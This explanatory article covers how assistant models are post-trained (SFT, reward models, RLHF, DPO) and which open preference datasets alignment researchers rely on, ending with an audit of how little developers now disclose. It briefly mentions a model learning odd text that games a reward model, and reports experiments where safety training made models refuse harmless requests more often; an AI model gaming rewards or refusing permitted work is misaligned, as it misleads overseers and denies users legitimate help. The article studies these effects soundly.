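# Open and closed training data in AI alignment research

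## How assistants are trained, and what counts as open data

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. To turn one into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, developers train it further on instruction data, which pairs prompts with good answers, and on preference data, which records which of two answers a judge liked better. This later training shapes much of what users notice, such as the tone of replies and which requests the assistant refuses. The companies with the strongest models publish little of the data behind it, which limits what researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems behave as people intend, can learn about those models' behaviour. In *Lecture 8* of his course on training assistants, Nathan Lambert points out that OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, but that outsiders cannot currently check whether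 a finished model reflects the instructions the company gave its annotators.

### From raw text to an assistant

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, publishes every stage of its Olmo models, which makes them a good worked example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Ai2 first pre-trains each model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text (words or fragments of words). At each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Ai2 then runs a shorter stage, midtraining, on 100 billion tokens weighted towards code, mathematics and question answering, followed by another stage on long documents. The result is a base model, which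 continues text fluently but does not reliably answer requests.

Midtraining overlaps with the next phase. Ai2 deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning in the midtraining mix to prepare the model for that phase. An outsider with only the later datasets would miss part of the instruction data that shaped the model.

Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on instruction data. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, uses a silly example. A system message, which holds the developer's background instructions, asks for a friendly chatbot that always answers in the style of a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. To make a training example out of this, someone has to add the reply that the model ought to give, say a line of pirate talk to the effect that the number is zero. Software joins the parts into one string, with markers that show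 who is speaking, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is everything before the reply, $y_t$ is the reply's $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ is the reply's earlier tokens, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns with its current parameters $\theta$. This is the pre-training loss, except that developers usually leave the system and user text out of the sum, so the model is trained to predict only the reply.

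Instruction sets have grown quickly. Lambert puts the set for Tülu 3, a 2024 training recipe from Ai2, at about 300 million tokens, and the set for Olmo 3's reasoning model, about a year later, at about 20 billion. Language models now write most of the replies in such sets. The Olmo 3 set is still well under one percent the size of the pre-training text. Post-training takes up a larger share of the computing time. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took roughly 56 days to train, about 47 for the base model and about 9 for post-training.

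### Preference pairs and the reward model

SFT needs someone to write a good answer. Choosing the better of two answers is easier for both people and models, and preference data is built from such choices. In one example from Lambert's lecture, the prompt is "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence." The chosen answer cites Rayleigh scattering, in which molecules in the air scatter the short blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the long ones. The rejected answer gives no explanation beyond light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". The dataset stores the prompt, both answers and a record of which one was chosen.

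In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use such pairs to train a reward model. This is often a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer on top that outputs a single number $r$, the score of an answer. To connect scores with labels they assume a model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

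The function $\sigma$, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the recorded choice, averaged over all the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{R} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the reward model gives the Rayleigh answer 2.5 and the vague one 1.5. The gap is 1, so the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$ and the loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$. With equal scores, the probability would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69. If the reward model instead scored the vague answer higher by 1, the loss would be 1.31, and the correction to the scores would be nearly three times as strong as in the first case.

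The language model then generates answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the language model before this stage, usually the SFT model. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's answers have drifted from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that drift is penalized. Developers need the penalty because a reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training pairs. Without it, the language model could learn to produce odd text that happens to score well.

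### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. They start from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution. The best possible model takes each answer's old probability, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales so that everything sums to one:

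$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it very expensive even to estimate. But one can turn the equation round and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels. Substituting the model in training for the ideal one gives the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

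$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the preference dataset and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. Each example has a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ (the winner) and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the loser). $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model, and $\sigma$ and $\beta$ have the same roles as before. The ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how much more likely the answer $y$ has become since the start of training, and $\beta$ times its logarithm acts as the reward.

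Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has multiplied the chosen answer's probability by $e^5$ (about 148) and divided the rejected answer's probability by the same factor. The implied reward gap is then $0.1 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 5 = 1$, which gives the same probability (0.73) and loss (0.31) as in the reward model's example.

DPO trains on a fixed file of pairs, so the model doesn't have to generate new answers during training. This suits people who have to work with public data, and Rafailov and colleagues remark that in practice one would prefer to reuse public datasets rather than gather new judgements. Olmo 3 also uses DPO for this stage.

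Its last stage is again reinforcement learning, but a program replaces the reward model wherever the task allows. The program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs the model's code against tests. Nobody has to judge pairs of responses, but the earlier training data still matters. Ettinger and colleagues note that leading open work on this kind of training used models whose pre-training and midtraining data outsiders had not seen. If that data contained the test questions, a problem called contamination, a spurious reward can raise scores as effectively as a true one.

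### Whose answers the labels compare

A preference label ranks only the answers that the annotator saw. Both answers may be wrong, or both right, and a model can still learn from the pair, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF. The Bradley–Terry probability likewise depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. The DPO loss can even fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one becomes less likely faster. So a dataset of comparisons between two weak models shows which of their answers was better, but gives little idea of how a stronger model should improve on its own answers.

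That is one reason practitioners prefer on-policy data, meaning pairs whose answers come from the model in training or a closely related model. Another is that every model has its own habits of phrasing and its own typical mistakes. If the pairs come from elsewhere, training may lower the probability of answers the model would hardly ever have given, while its real mistakes never appear among the rejected answers. Still, Lambert concedes that the need for on-policy data "is not well documented", and the experimental results are more divided than the common advice suggests.

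Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, compared training methods on small artificial problems and on full-scale language models. They found that sampling from the model during training helps most when the starting model rarely gives the best answers. Repeated sampling then gradually moves the model towards those answers. If the model already gives them often, a fixed dataset can do well enough.

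Two later results support the common advice, with reservations. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, trained EuroLLM-9B on answers from a smaller model, aya-3B, with the rest of the procedure unchanged. Scores rose by at most 1.7 points and often stayed flat or fell slightly, whereas training on EuroLLM's own answers had brought improvements in 10 of 14 settings. The paper attributes the difference to the source of the answers rather than their quality, but quality is hard to rule out when the model writing the answers is a third the size of the one being trained. *RewardBench 2* (2025) used PPO to train the same Tülu 3 model with each of 17 reward models, from a starting average of 54.1 on nine tasks. Decent reward models with the same ancestry as that model raised the average to around 60, about as high as DPO had. Reward models built on Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct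 often failed to help, including some that scored among the highest for accuracy, even though Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct descend from the same base model. Lambert cites this work as evidence for on-policy preference data, but it varied the reward model's ancestry and training data and did not isolate the effect of who wrote the answers in the preference pairs.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) present the strongest counter-evidence in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*. They trained each of three models with DPO, once on the existing answers in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and once on the model's own answers to the same prompts. One automatic judge labelled both sets, so the preference standard was the same. The table shows the change in length-corrected win rate against reference answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that uses a language model as judge.

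| Starting model | Trained on existing answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +3.14 | +9.45 |
| Zephyr-7B (SFT only) | +12.65 | +5.58 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | +0.16 | −1.60 |

Llama-3, which Meta had already post-trained extensively, improved about three times as much from training on its own answers as from training on other models' answers. Zephyr initially improved more from other models' answers. After one round of training on those, however, a second round on Zephyr's own answers added 12.51 points, while a second round on other models' answers added 3.00. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model early in preference training needs variety, which other models' answers supply, and only later gains more from refining what it already produces.

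Whether on-policy or off-policy answers work better also depends on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) held the algorithm fixed and changed only the source of the answers. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on-policy pairs were better than off-policy pairs by 5.72 points on mathematics prompts and 7.02 on coding, but worse by 2.85 on creative writing and 3.29 on personal recommendations. Over all prompts, the two sources scored almost the same (27.28 for on-policy and 27.87 for off-policy), and an even mixture scored 29.41.

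So old public preference pairs are still useful, especially for a model at the start of preference training. Their prompts stay useful longer than their answers, because anyone can run the prompts through a new model to collect fresh answers, as both of these studies did. A person or an automated judge then has to compare the new answers.

### Grades of openness

How much of this an outsider can see depends on what the developer releases, and the word "open" doesn't reliably indicate what that is. *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on training a small model cheaply, notes that "open model" covers substantially different release practices. Four grades of openness are enough for most purposes.

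The lowest level of openness is access through an interface, as with ChatGPT. Outsiders send prompts and read replies, and the company can change the model behind the interface at any time. The next level is open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Researchers can run them on their own machines, examine their internal computations and train them further. The developer still chooses which weights to release. Alibaba published its assistant Qwen 3 32B but not, as Ettinger and colleagues note, its base model, so outsiders cannot compare the model before and after post-training.

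A middle grade of openness adds some of the training data. A recent example is Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a model for text, images, video and audio. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia reveals what really goes into a modern multimodal model*, the company released the weights, the training pipelines and parts of the training data, and named the rival models that generated much of the synthetic data. Most developers disclose much less. Still, a researcher can confirm that a particular example was in the training set only if it appears in the published part, and can never confirm that it was absent.

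Fully open models come with their training data, code, recipe and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Ai2 calls the whole package the "model flow". Olmo 3 is one fully open model, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another, trained on AMD chips, with checkpoints from every major stage and the data mixtures behind them. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), from a Swiss project, shares more of its preference data than many releases do. It includes both the finished pairs and the larger pool of annotated answers from which the team built them, so that others can pair the answers differently. Users must accept a use policy to download the final weights, which shows that "fully open" describes what a developer discloses and that such a model can still come with conditions.

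Open human preference data is scarce even among the most open models. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, writes that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data together with the methods used to collect it. This is partly because the companies that supply human annotators often forbid publication in their default terms, so a laboratory that wants to release its preference data has to negotiate for the right.

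### "Open source" without the data

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open source for software, has produced an equivalent for AI. BigDATAwire (2024) reported the release of version 1.0 that October. The definition requires the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "Data Information", which means enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system". The developer must describe all the data, including how it was selected and labelled, and list what is publicly available or for sale and where to get it. A developer can meet these terms without publishing the whole dataset, whereas open-source software must make its source code available.

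The Open Source Initiative (OSI) deliberately chose not to require developers to publish all their training data. Its *Explaining the concept of Data information* argues that such a requirement would put open-source developers at a disadvantage against closed ones, because anyone who distributes a large dataset across borders runs into privacy law, copyright and other rights. For example, a hospital may be allowed to train on medical records but forbidden to share them. The OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts data into four classes. Developers must share data that they can legally reshare, and must say where to find data that is public or obtainable for a fee. For data that they cannot share, a detailed description is enough. Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* reports critics' view that a model is not truly open source unless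 its data is public too, since without the data nobody can fully reproduce the model or check it for security.

The definition is still stricter than everyday usage. When volunteers tested it on existing models, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components or because of their legal terms. To comply, a company with a leading assistant would have to disclose its labelling procedures, and outsiders would learn far more about its preference data than they know today. It is less clear whether the company could withhold the preference pairs themselves. The OSI lets developers withhold data they cannot share "for explainable reasons" and gives personal information as its example, but it does not say whether a contract with a vendor would count. If such a contract counted, outsiders could collect a similar dataset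 and train a similar model, but they could not look up which comparisons had taught the original to behave as it does.

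## The public preference and instruction datasets, and who depends on them

Few researchers outside the large companies collect their own preference data. Shen, Sharma and Qin write in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that developers would ideally gather comparisons for each application, but often train reward models on "a select few" public datasets. Lambert explains that collecting human comparisons requires a large budget, long written instructions and usually a contract with a specialist vendor, so many teams new to RLHF skip it. They use labels from an AI model or download an existing reward model instead.

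Companies, unlike outsiders, also have access to the conversations people hold with their products every day. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) argue in *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* that this leaves academic and open-source researchers "far behind". They add that most public collections are not updated, although people's requests and preferences change. Attempts to collect conversations continuously for public use have been short-lived. ShareGPT, a browser extension for sharing ChatGPT conversations, gathered more than 400,000 of them, and about 90,000 became a public dataset before the service's API closed.

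What the public datasets contain determines how much dependence on them matters. Two datasets of the same size can differ in who wrote the prompts, which models answered them and who judged the answers, and each difference rules out some research questions.

### Where the public data comes from

The table gives basic facts about several widely used datasets. The figure for the Tülu 3 mixture is calculated from percentages in a dataset comparison described below.

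| Dataset | What it contains | Who judged the answers | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Conversations between annotators and an Anthropic model | The same annotators | About 160,000 conversations |
| PRISM | Conversations between survey participants and 21 models | The participants | 1,500 participants |
| WildChat | Conversations between members of the public and ChatGPT | Nobody | Over 1 million conversations |
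| UltraFeedback | Prompts with four model-written answers each | GPT-4 | 64,000 prompts |
| Tülu 3 preference mixture | Prompts with a chosen and a rejected answer | AI models | About 270,000 pairs |
| UltraChat | Conversations generated with an OpenAI model | Nobody | 774,000 training examples |

HH-RLHF (the "HH" stands for "helpful and harmless") dates from 2022. Annotators talked with one of Anthropic's early models and picked the better of its two replies. According to Lambert, they graded each preference on an eight-point scale that didn't allow ties, but Anthropic reduced the grade to a win or loss when it trained its reward model, so "slightly better" and "far better" counted the same.

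The annotator here also wrote the prompts, and may have favoured replies that agreed with them. Lambert lists this as an open question about preference data in general and credits it to John Schulman, who led the work on the PPO algorithm. Having a second person judge the replies might reduce this bias, but it would make long conversations impractical, because the first person would have to wait for a verdict before typing each new message.

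OpenAI released comparisons from two narrower projects of the same era. Annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts in one, and answers from WebGPT, a model that looked things up on the web, in the other. Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR". Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, still count a collection of these summaries among the best-known sets of demonstrations. A model trained on it learns to summarise forum posts, which is a small part of what an assistant does.

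Volunteers and company staff have written instruction data too. Volunteers for the OpenAssistant project wrote both sides of its conversations, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues left it out of their collection of exchanges between people and models. The software company Databricks had its employees write the Dolly dataset. Such data is free of the quirks of older AI models, but it doesn't record how people respond when a model answers them. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) takes its labels from votes on Reddit comments. These labels are very cheap, but people can upvote a joke as easily as a helpful answer, and the texts being compared were written by people, not models.

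Recorded conversations, such as WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and the Chatbot Arena releases, come closer to real use because members of the public typed the prompts for their own purposes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues merged several such sources, including HH-RLHF and PRISM, into one format, which produced more than 2.3 million conversations with over 40 models. Most of the records are unsuitable for training a reward model as they stand, because they have only one reply per prompt and therefore no comparison. Chatbot Arena is an exception because its visitors see answers from two models side by side and vote for one or declare a tie.

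Don-Yehiya and colleagues report that the datasets they merged mainly have open licences, but they tell users to check each one separately. At the time of their paper, researchers also had to accept terms of use before downloading WildChat and the Arena data. To protect privacy, the team runs software over newly contributed conversations to remove names, addresses and phone numbers, but warns that nobody should assume any shared text is fully anonymous. Deleting a conversation after publication does little for the person who wrote it, since others have probably already downloaded it.

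### Whose preferences the data records

Most preference datasets pool many people's judgements as if they came from one person, but PRISM was designed to show how people differ. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses PRISM as its running example because the dataset records each participant's demographic and social details along with their preferences. The survey describes the 1,500 participants as spread across 75 countries, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues specify that participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38.

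A small calculation shows why those details are useful. Suppose ten people compare the same two answers, and six of them always prefer answer A while four always prefer answer B. A reward model that sees only the pooled labels fits a 0.6 probability that A wins. Under the Bradley–Terry formula from the previous section, this corresponds to a score gap of

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

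Ten people who were all nearly indifferent, and who each picked A six times out of ten, would produce the same gap. The first case has two groups with firm and opposite views, and the second has one group with hardly any view at all, but training pushes the language model towards A equally hard in both. However many pooled labels there are, a researcher can't tell the cases apart or fit separate scores for separate groups without a record of who gave which label.

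PRISM is better suited to studying disagreement between people than to improving a strong assistant. In an exchange that Liu and colleagues reproduce, a participant asks who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answers "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The participant prefers GPT-4's answer. The exchange is still a good record of what someone valued, but it is weak training data for a current model, which would rarely make the mistake in the rejected answer.

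PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University, separates judgements differently, labelling answers for helpfulness and for harmlessness, so the more helpful of two answers can also be the more harmful. This matters because users sometimes prefer harmful answers. Someone who asks how to make a weapon, for example, may well find the more detailed reply more helpful.

*Suan* (Cherednichenko and Klypa, 2026) describes one method that relies on such labels, a variant of DPO called SafeDPO. It needs a yes-or-no safety label for each answer, so it would not work on a dataset that recorded only which answer was preferred overall. If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, SafeDPO swaps them, and if both are unsafe, it discards the pair. It also changes the DPO loss so that a difference in safety affects how strongly the pair counts.

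### Datasets written or judged by AI models

Language models wrote much of the newer public data. Alpaca pairs instructions with answers that an OpenAI model wrote, and UltraChat contains longer conversations produced in a similar way. Ai2's Tülu 3 mixture and its successor Dolci, the post-training data for Olmo 3, also use a lot of model-written text.

UltraFeedback is the best-known preference set of this kind. It has 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from a mix of open and proprietary models. GPT-4 assessed the answers on criteria including helpfulness and honesty. Zeng and colleagues note that Zephyr-7B-β, a widely used open chat model, was trained partly on it.

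UltraFeedback's labels are scores for single answers, so researchers have to convert them into pairs before training with DPO. The common recipe, as Lambert describes it, takes the highest-rated answer as the winner and a randomly picked lower-rated one as the loser. Four answers could yield up to six pairs, and this recipe keeps one, so two research groups can both report training on UltraFeedback but have trained on different comparisons. The random choice also affects how hard the comparison is. If the loser is the worst of the four, the model learns to avoid an obvious failure, and if it is the runner-up, the model gets a finer distinction that is more likely to be noise.

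### What researchers still train on in 2026

Researchers still use old datasets. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) used HH-RLHF for the main dialogue experiment in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, a paper on models that can shift between goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness on request. They randomly drew 8,000 of the roughly 160,000 dialogues for training and another 2,000 for testing. For their safety experiment, they used a 10,000-example version of PKU-SafeRLHF, with 8,000 examples for training.

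The paper depends on HH-RLHF mainly for its prompts. At each training step, its method takes a prompt from the dataset, has the current model write two new answers, and scores them with several public reward models. This step doesn't use the answers that Anthropic's annotators compared in 2022, or the choices they made. For humour, one of the paper's three goals, the signal came entirely from a reward model, since Anthropic collected its data for helpfulness and harmlessness. The standards for judging answers therefore come from other people's reward models, and what "harmless" means in this experiment depends on the data those models were trained on.

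The other paper that uses PKU-SafeRLHF depends on public data more directly. Cherednichenko and Klypa compared methods of safety training on eight families of open models, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3. They started from the base version of each model so that earlier post-training would not affect the comparison. They then trained all eight on Alpaca to follow instructions and on PKU-SafeRLHF to prefer safe answers.

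They found that DPO and SafeDPO made the models much more resistant to harmful requests, but made them refuse harmless ones more often and lowered the quality of their answers. IPO, a variant of DPO that keeps the gap between the two answers from growing without limit, caused few needless refusals but added little safety. Their own method, Suan, gave the best balance.

The experiment covers eight model families with different pre-training data, so it can show that the trade-off between safety and needless refusal isn't peculiar to Llama. But all eight were trained on the same instruction dataset and the same preference dataset, so the experiment can't determine whether the trade-off comes from DPO itself or from the way PKU-SafeRLHF's pairs represent safety. Running the same comparison on a second safety dataset would help to separate the two.

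The test data overlaps in origin as well. One benchmark for answer quality was AlpacaEval. According to Zeng and colleagues, its 805 instructions represent what people typed into the web demonstration of the Alpaca model. A model trained on Alpaca's instructions is therefore tested on questions from a closely related source. This shouldn't favour one method over another, since every method in the comparison started from Alpaca, but it makes the scores a poor guide to how the models would handle requests from other users.

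Two papers are too few to show how common this is across the field, but they are consistent with what the surveys recommend to newcomers. Zeng and colleagues give HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback as their two examples of well-known preference datasets, and Liu and colleagues list the same two after PRISM. A student who picks a dataset from either survey will most likely start with HH-RLHF's labels from 2022 or UltraFeedback's labels from GPT-4.

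### Five preference datasets compared

So much research depends on a few datasets that their quality matters a good deal, but until recently nobody had compared the main ones under equal conditions. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five of them in *When Data Is the Algorithm*: the Tülu 3 preference mixture, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer (human judgements released by Nvidia), Code-Preference-Pairs (programming tasks only) and the ORPO mix, a general collection.

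They fine-tuned two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on Tülu's instruction data. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of each fine-tuned model on each preference dataset, keeping the training settings the same. They tested the resulting models on fourteen benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and the ability to follow precise instructions. The table shows the gain in average score over the fine-tuned starting model. The last row is UltraMix, a mixture the team built from all five datasets.

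| Preference data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 preference mixture | +3.87 | +3.01 |
| ORPO mix | +2.00 | +1.97 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.30 | +1.84 |
| HelpSteer | +0.35 | +0.47 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | +0.07 | +1.56 |
| UltraMix | +5.95 | +5.50 |

Scores on individual tests rose and fell by large amounts that the averages don't show. Code-Preference-Pairs raised Llama's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 57.93 to 70.68, but lowered its score on a set of school science questions from 54.95 to 45.05. Djuhera and colleagues repeated the experiment on six other open models, each with its own earlier fine-tuning, and the Tülu mixture was again the best of the five sets for all six. Some of the other sets lowered scores. SmolLM-3, a model with 3 billion parameters, fell from 46.61 to 45.69 after preference training on the ORPO mix.

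The ranking doesn't separate quality from quantity. The Tülu mixture is by far the largest of the five, and the paper suggests that HelpSteer's small size limited its performance. A fairer test of quality would use the same number of pairs from each dataset.

To look at quality directly, the team had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct label each prompt by task, difficulty and clarity. It rated at least three quarters of the prompts in the other four sets as good or excellent, but rated 35 percent of HelpSteer's as average or worse, often because the request was vague or lacked context. Since people do write vague requests, a prompt with a low rating may be a bad basis for a benchmark score but still typical of what an assistant has to deal with.

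A separate reward model, FsfairX, then scored the chosen and rejected answers. In four of the sets, its scores matched the recorded choice for only 70 to 80 percent of pairs. The match rate was higher for Code-Preference-Pairs, where a syntax error or a missing feature often makes the worse answer easy to spot. Djuhera and colleagues describe the mismatched pairs as potentially misaligned and conclude that wrong preference orders are common in public data.

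That conclusion goes somewhat further than the measurement supports. FsfairX also learned from preference datasets, so when it disagrees with a label, either could be wrong. A second reward model gave similar results, which makes a quirk of FsfairX less likely but doesn't rule out a fault that both models share. A model and a label can also disagree without either being wrong, if the two answers are about equally good. If the true score gap is 0.2, the Bradley–Terry probability that the better answer wins is about 0.55, and two independent judges who follow that probability will agree only about 50.5 percent of the time ($0.55^2 + 0.45^2$). In HelpSteer the score differences cluster around zero, so many of its disputed labels may be close calls rather than errors.

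The labels were still useful for choosing data. To build UltraMix, the team first kept pairs with a clear prompt, a nontrivial task and a chosen answer that FsfairX scored above the rejected one. It dropped pairs whose chosen answer scored low compared with the rest of its dataset. It also removed many duplicates, since the Tülu mixture contains a substantial part of UltraFeedback. This left 170,000 pairs. On average, a model trained on them did slightly better than one trained on the Tülu mixture, but it was worse at programming and at following precise instructions. The team then put back 17,000 pairs on mathematics and code and 3,000 on information seeking and reasoning. The final dataset had 190,000 pairs, 30 percent fewer than the Tülu mixture, and did better than it on all eight models.

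The paper's explanation for the weakness of the first version is less well supported than the final scores. It attributes the problem to a shortage of information-seeking prompts, which made up 48.6 percent of the Tülu mixture but 28.5 percent of the filtered set. But elsewhere the paper puts their share of the Tülu mixture at 38 percent, which would halve the shortfall. Its two figures for mathematics, 5.3 and 17 percent, are even further apart.

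The choice of benchmarks is a more serious limit for alignment research. Of the fourteen, only TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, comes near a typical alignment question. The paper treats its safety labels as having little impact and leaves them to an appendix. The filtering may also discard useful evidence about what people want, even if it raises test scores. A researcher studying where reward models mispredict human preferences needs the pairs that a person and a reward model rank differently, and UltraMix excludes every such pair that FsfairX could identify.

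### What is missing from open human data

Djuhera and colleagues complain that public preference datasets give too little information about individual examples. Most contain no labels for task or difficulty. Many record only which answer won, so users can't tell a narrow win from a clear one, and only a few include scores from human judges. The team has published its own labels for all five datasets, which partly fills the gap. But labels that a language model produces from a finished pair are only estimates of its difficulty or quality, and they can't show who made the choice or what instructions that person had.

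Lambert's statement that no open model has fully open human preference data is partly about this missing information. HH-RLHF and PRISM have provided public human labels for years, but to meet Lambert's standard, a developer would have to release a model, the human comparisons that trained it, and an account of the collection detailed enough for others to repeat or criticise.

His description of a typical project shows what such an account would include. The buyer and the vendor agree on a long set of instructions, including priorities and rules for awkward cases. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, are a well-known public example. Someone designs the annotators' screen and decides whether they can declare a tie. The annotators' answers arrive in weekly batches, and the team often throws out more of the early ones, while it and the annotators are still settling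 on a standard. Each of these decisions changes which preferences end up in the dataset.

According to Lambert, the closest existing candidates are Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference, the largest recent sets of human preferences that a developer has released for its models. He doesn't say which part of the standard they miss. His wording could mean that Nvidia has published only some of the human data behind its models, or that it hasn't described the collection fully enough. The first reading would fit the company's partial data release for Nemotron 3 Nano Omni.

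Without the annotation methods, researchers can conclude less even from a large, carefully made set of human labels. Annotators are prone to biases such as favoring long answers, certain kinds of formatting and agreement with their own opinions, and training can pass these biases on to the model. Researchers can count how often the longer answer won from the pairs alone, but they need the annotators' instructions to tell whether the annotators liked length or were following an instruction to reward thoroughness.

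## How companies stopped publishing alignment data, and why

OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT described in some detail the people who labelled the training data. It reported about 40 contractors, 53 percent of them in Southeast Asia and 17 percent in the United States. They ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs of answers for training the reward model. The paper even disclosed that the contractors' instructions were inconsistent, putting helpfulness first for labelling training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first for evaluating the finished model. For GPT-5, three years later, OpenAI wrote little more than that it had trained the models to follow its safety policies, invent fewer facts and be less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear).

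These details come from *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), an audit of what leading developers disclose about alignment. The audit is the most direct evidence of how disclosure has changed, because it covers preference data specifically rather than transparency in general.

### An audit of six model families

Chalkidis, a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, read the papers, technical reports and system cards (documents on capabilities and safety released with a new model) for OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. He looked for answers to ten questions. What goals did the company train the model towards, who chose them, and which took priority when they conflicted? How did annotators record their judgements, and how did the company hire and prepare them? Where did the prompts come from? Did the company filter the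 preference data, how much did it collect, how did it use the data, and did it publish any?

He graded each answer from 0 to 4, with 0 for no information, 1 or 2 for limited and vague information, 3 for a nearly complete account, and 4 for one that meets the standards of open science. Three of the six families (GPT, Claude and Llama) earned high grades for early projects, but their developers disclosed far less about later models, and nothing on some questions.

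In its 2022 paper, Anthropic described its annotators and reproduced parts of their instructions, and it released the HH-RLHF dataset alongside. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, the company wrote that it works with "data work platforms" that manage the workers, whose tasks include choosing between model outputs. Meta reported about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 and described the four-step scale on which annotators rated how strongly they preferred the response they chose. In the Llama 4 model card, it said in general terms that it combined human data from vendors with synthetic data. Google never gave the number of comparisons behind Gemini or Gemma. Alibaba explained in some detail how it selected prompts for Qwen 2, but not who its annotators were.

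Anthropic's 2022 work is the only project in the audit whose developer published its preference data. OpenAI's about 196,000 comparisons of summaries and WebGPT answers came from projects before InstructGPT, and Chalkidis considers them only loosely related to the GPT series.

Chalkidis wrote the audit's questions, read the documents and assigned the grades himself, and no second grader checked his work. The audit is also a working paper with some errors, such as dating GPT-4 to November 2023 when it came out that March. A bigger problem is that he based his questions partly on the early OpenAI and Anthropic papers, which made those papers more likely to score well. If a company now trains mostly on AI feedback, it has less to report about hiring annotators, so a low grade on that question doesn't necessarily mean it is hiding something.

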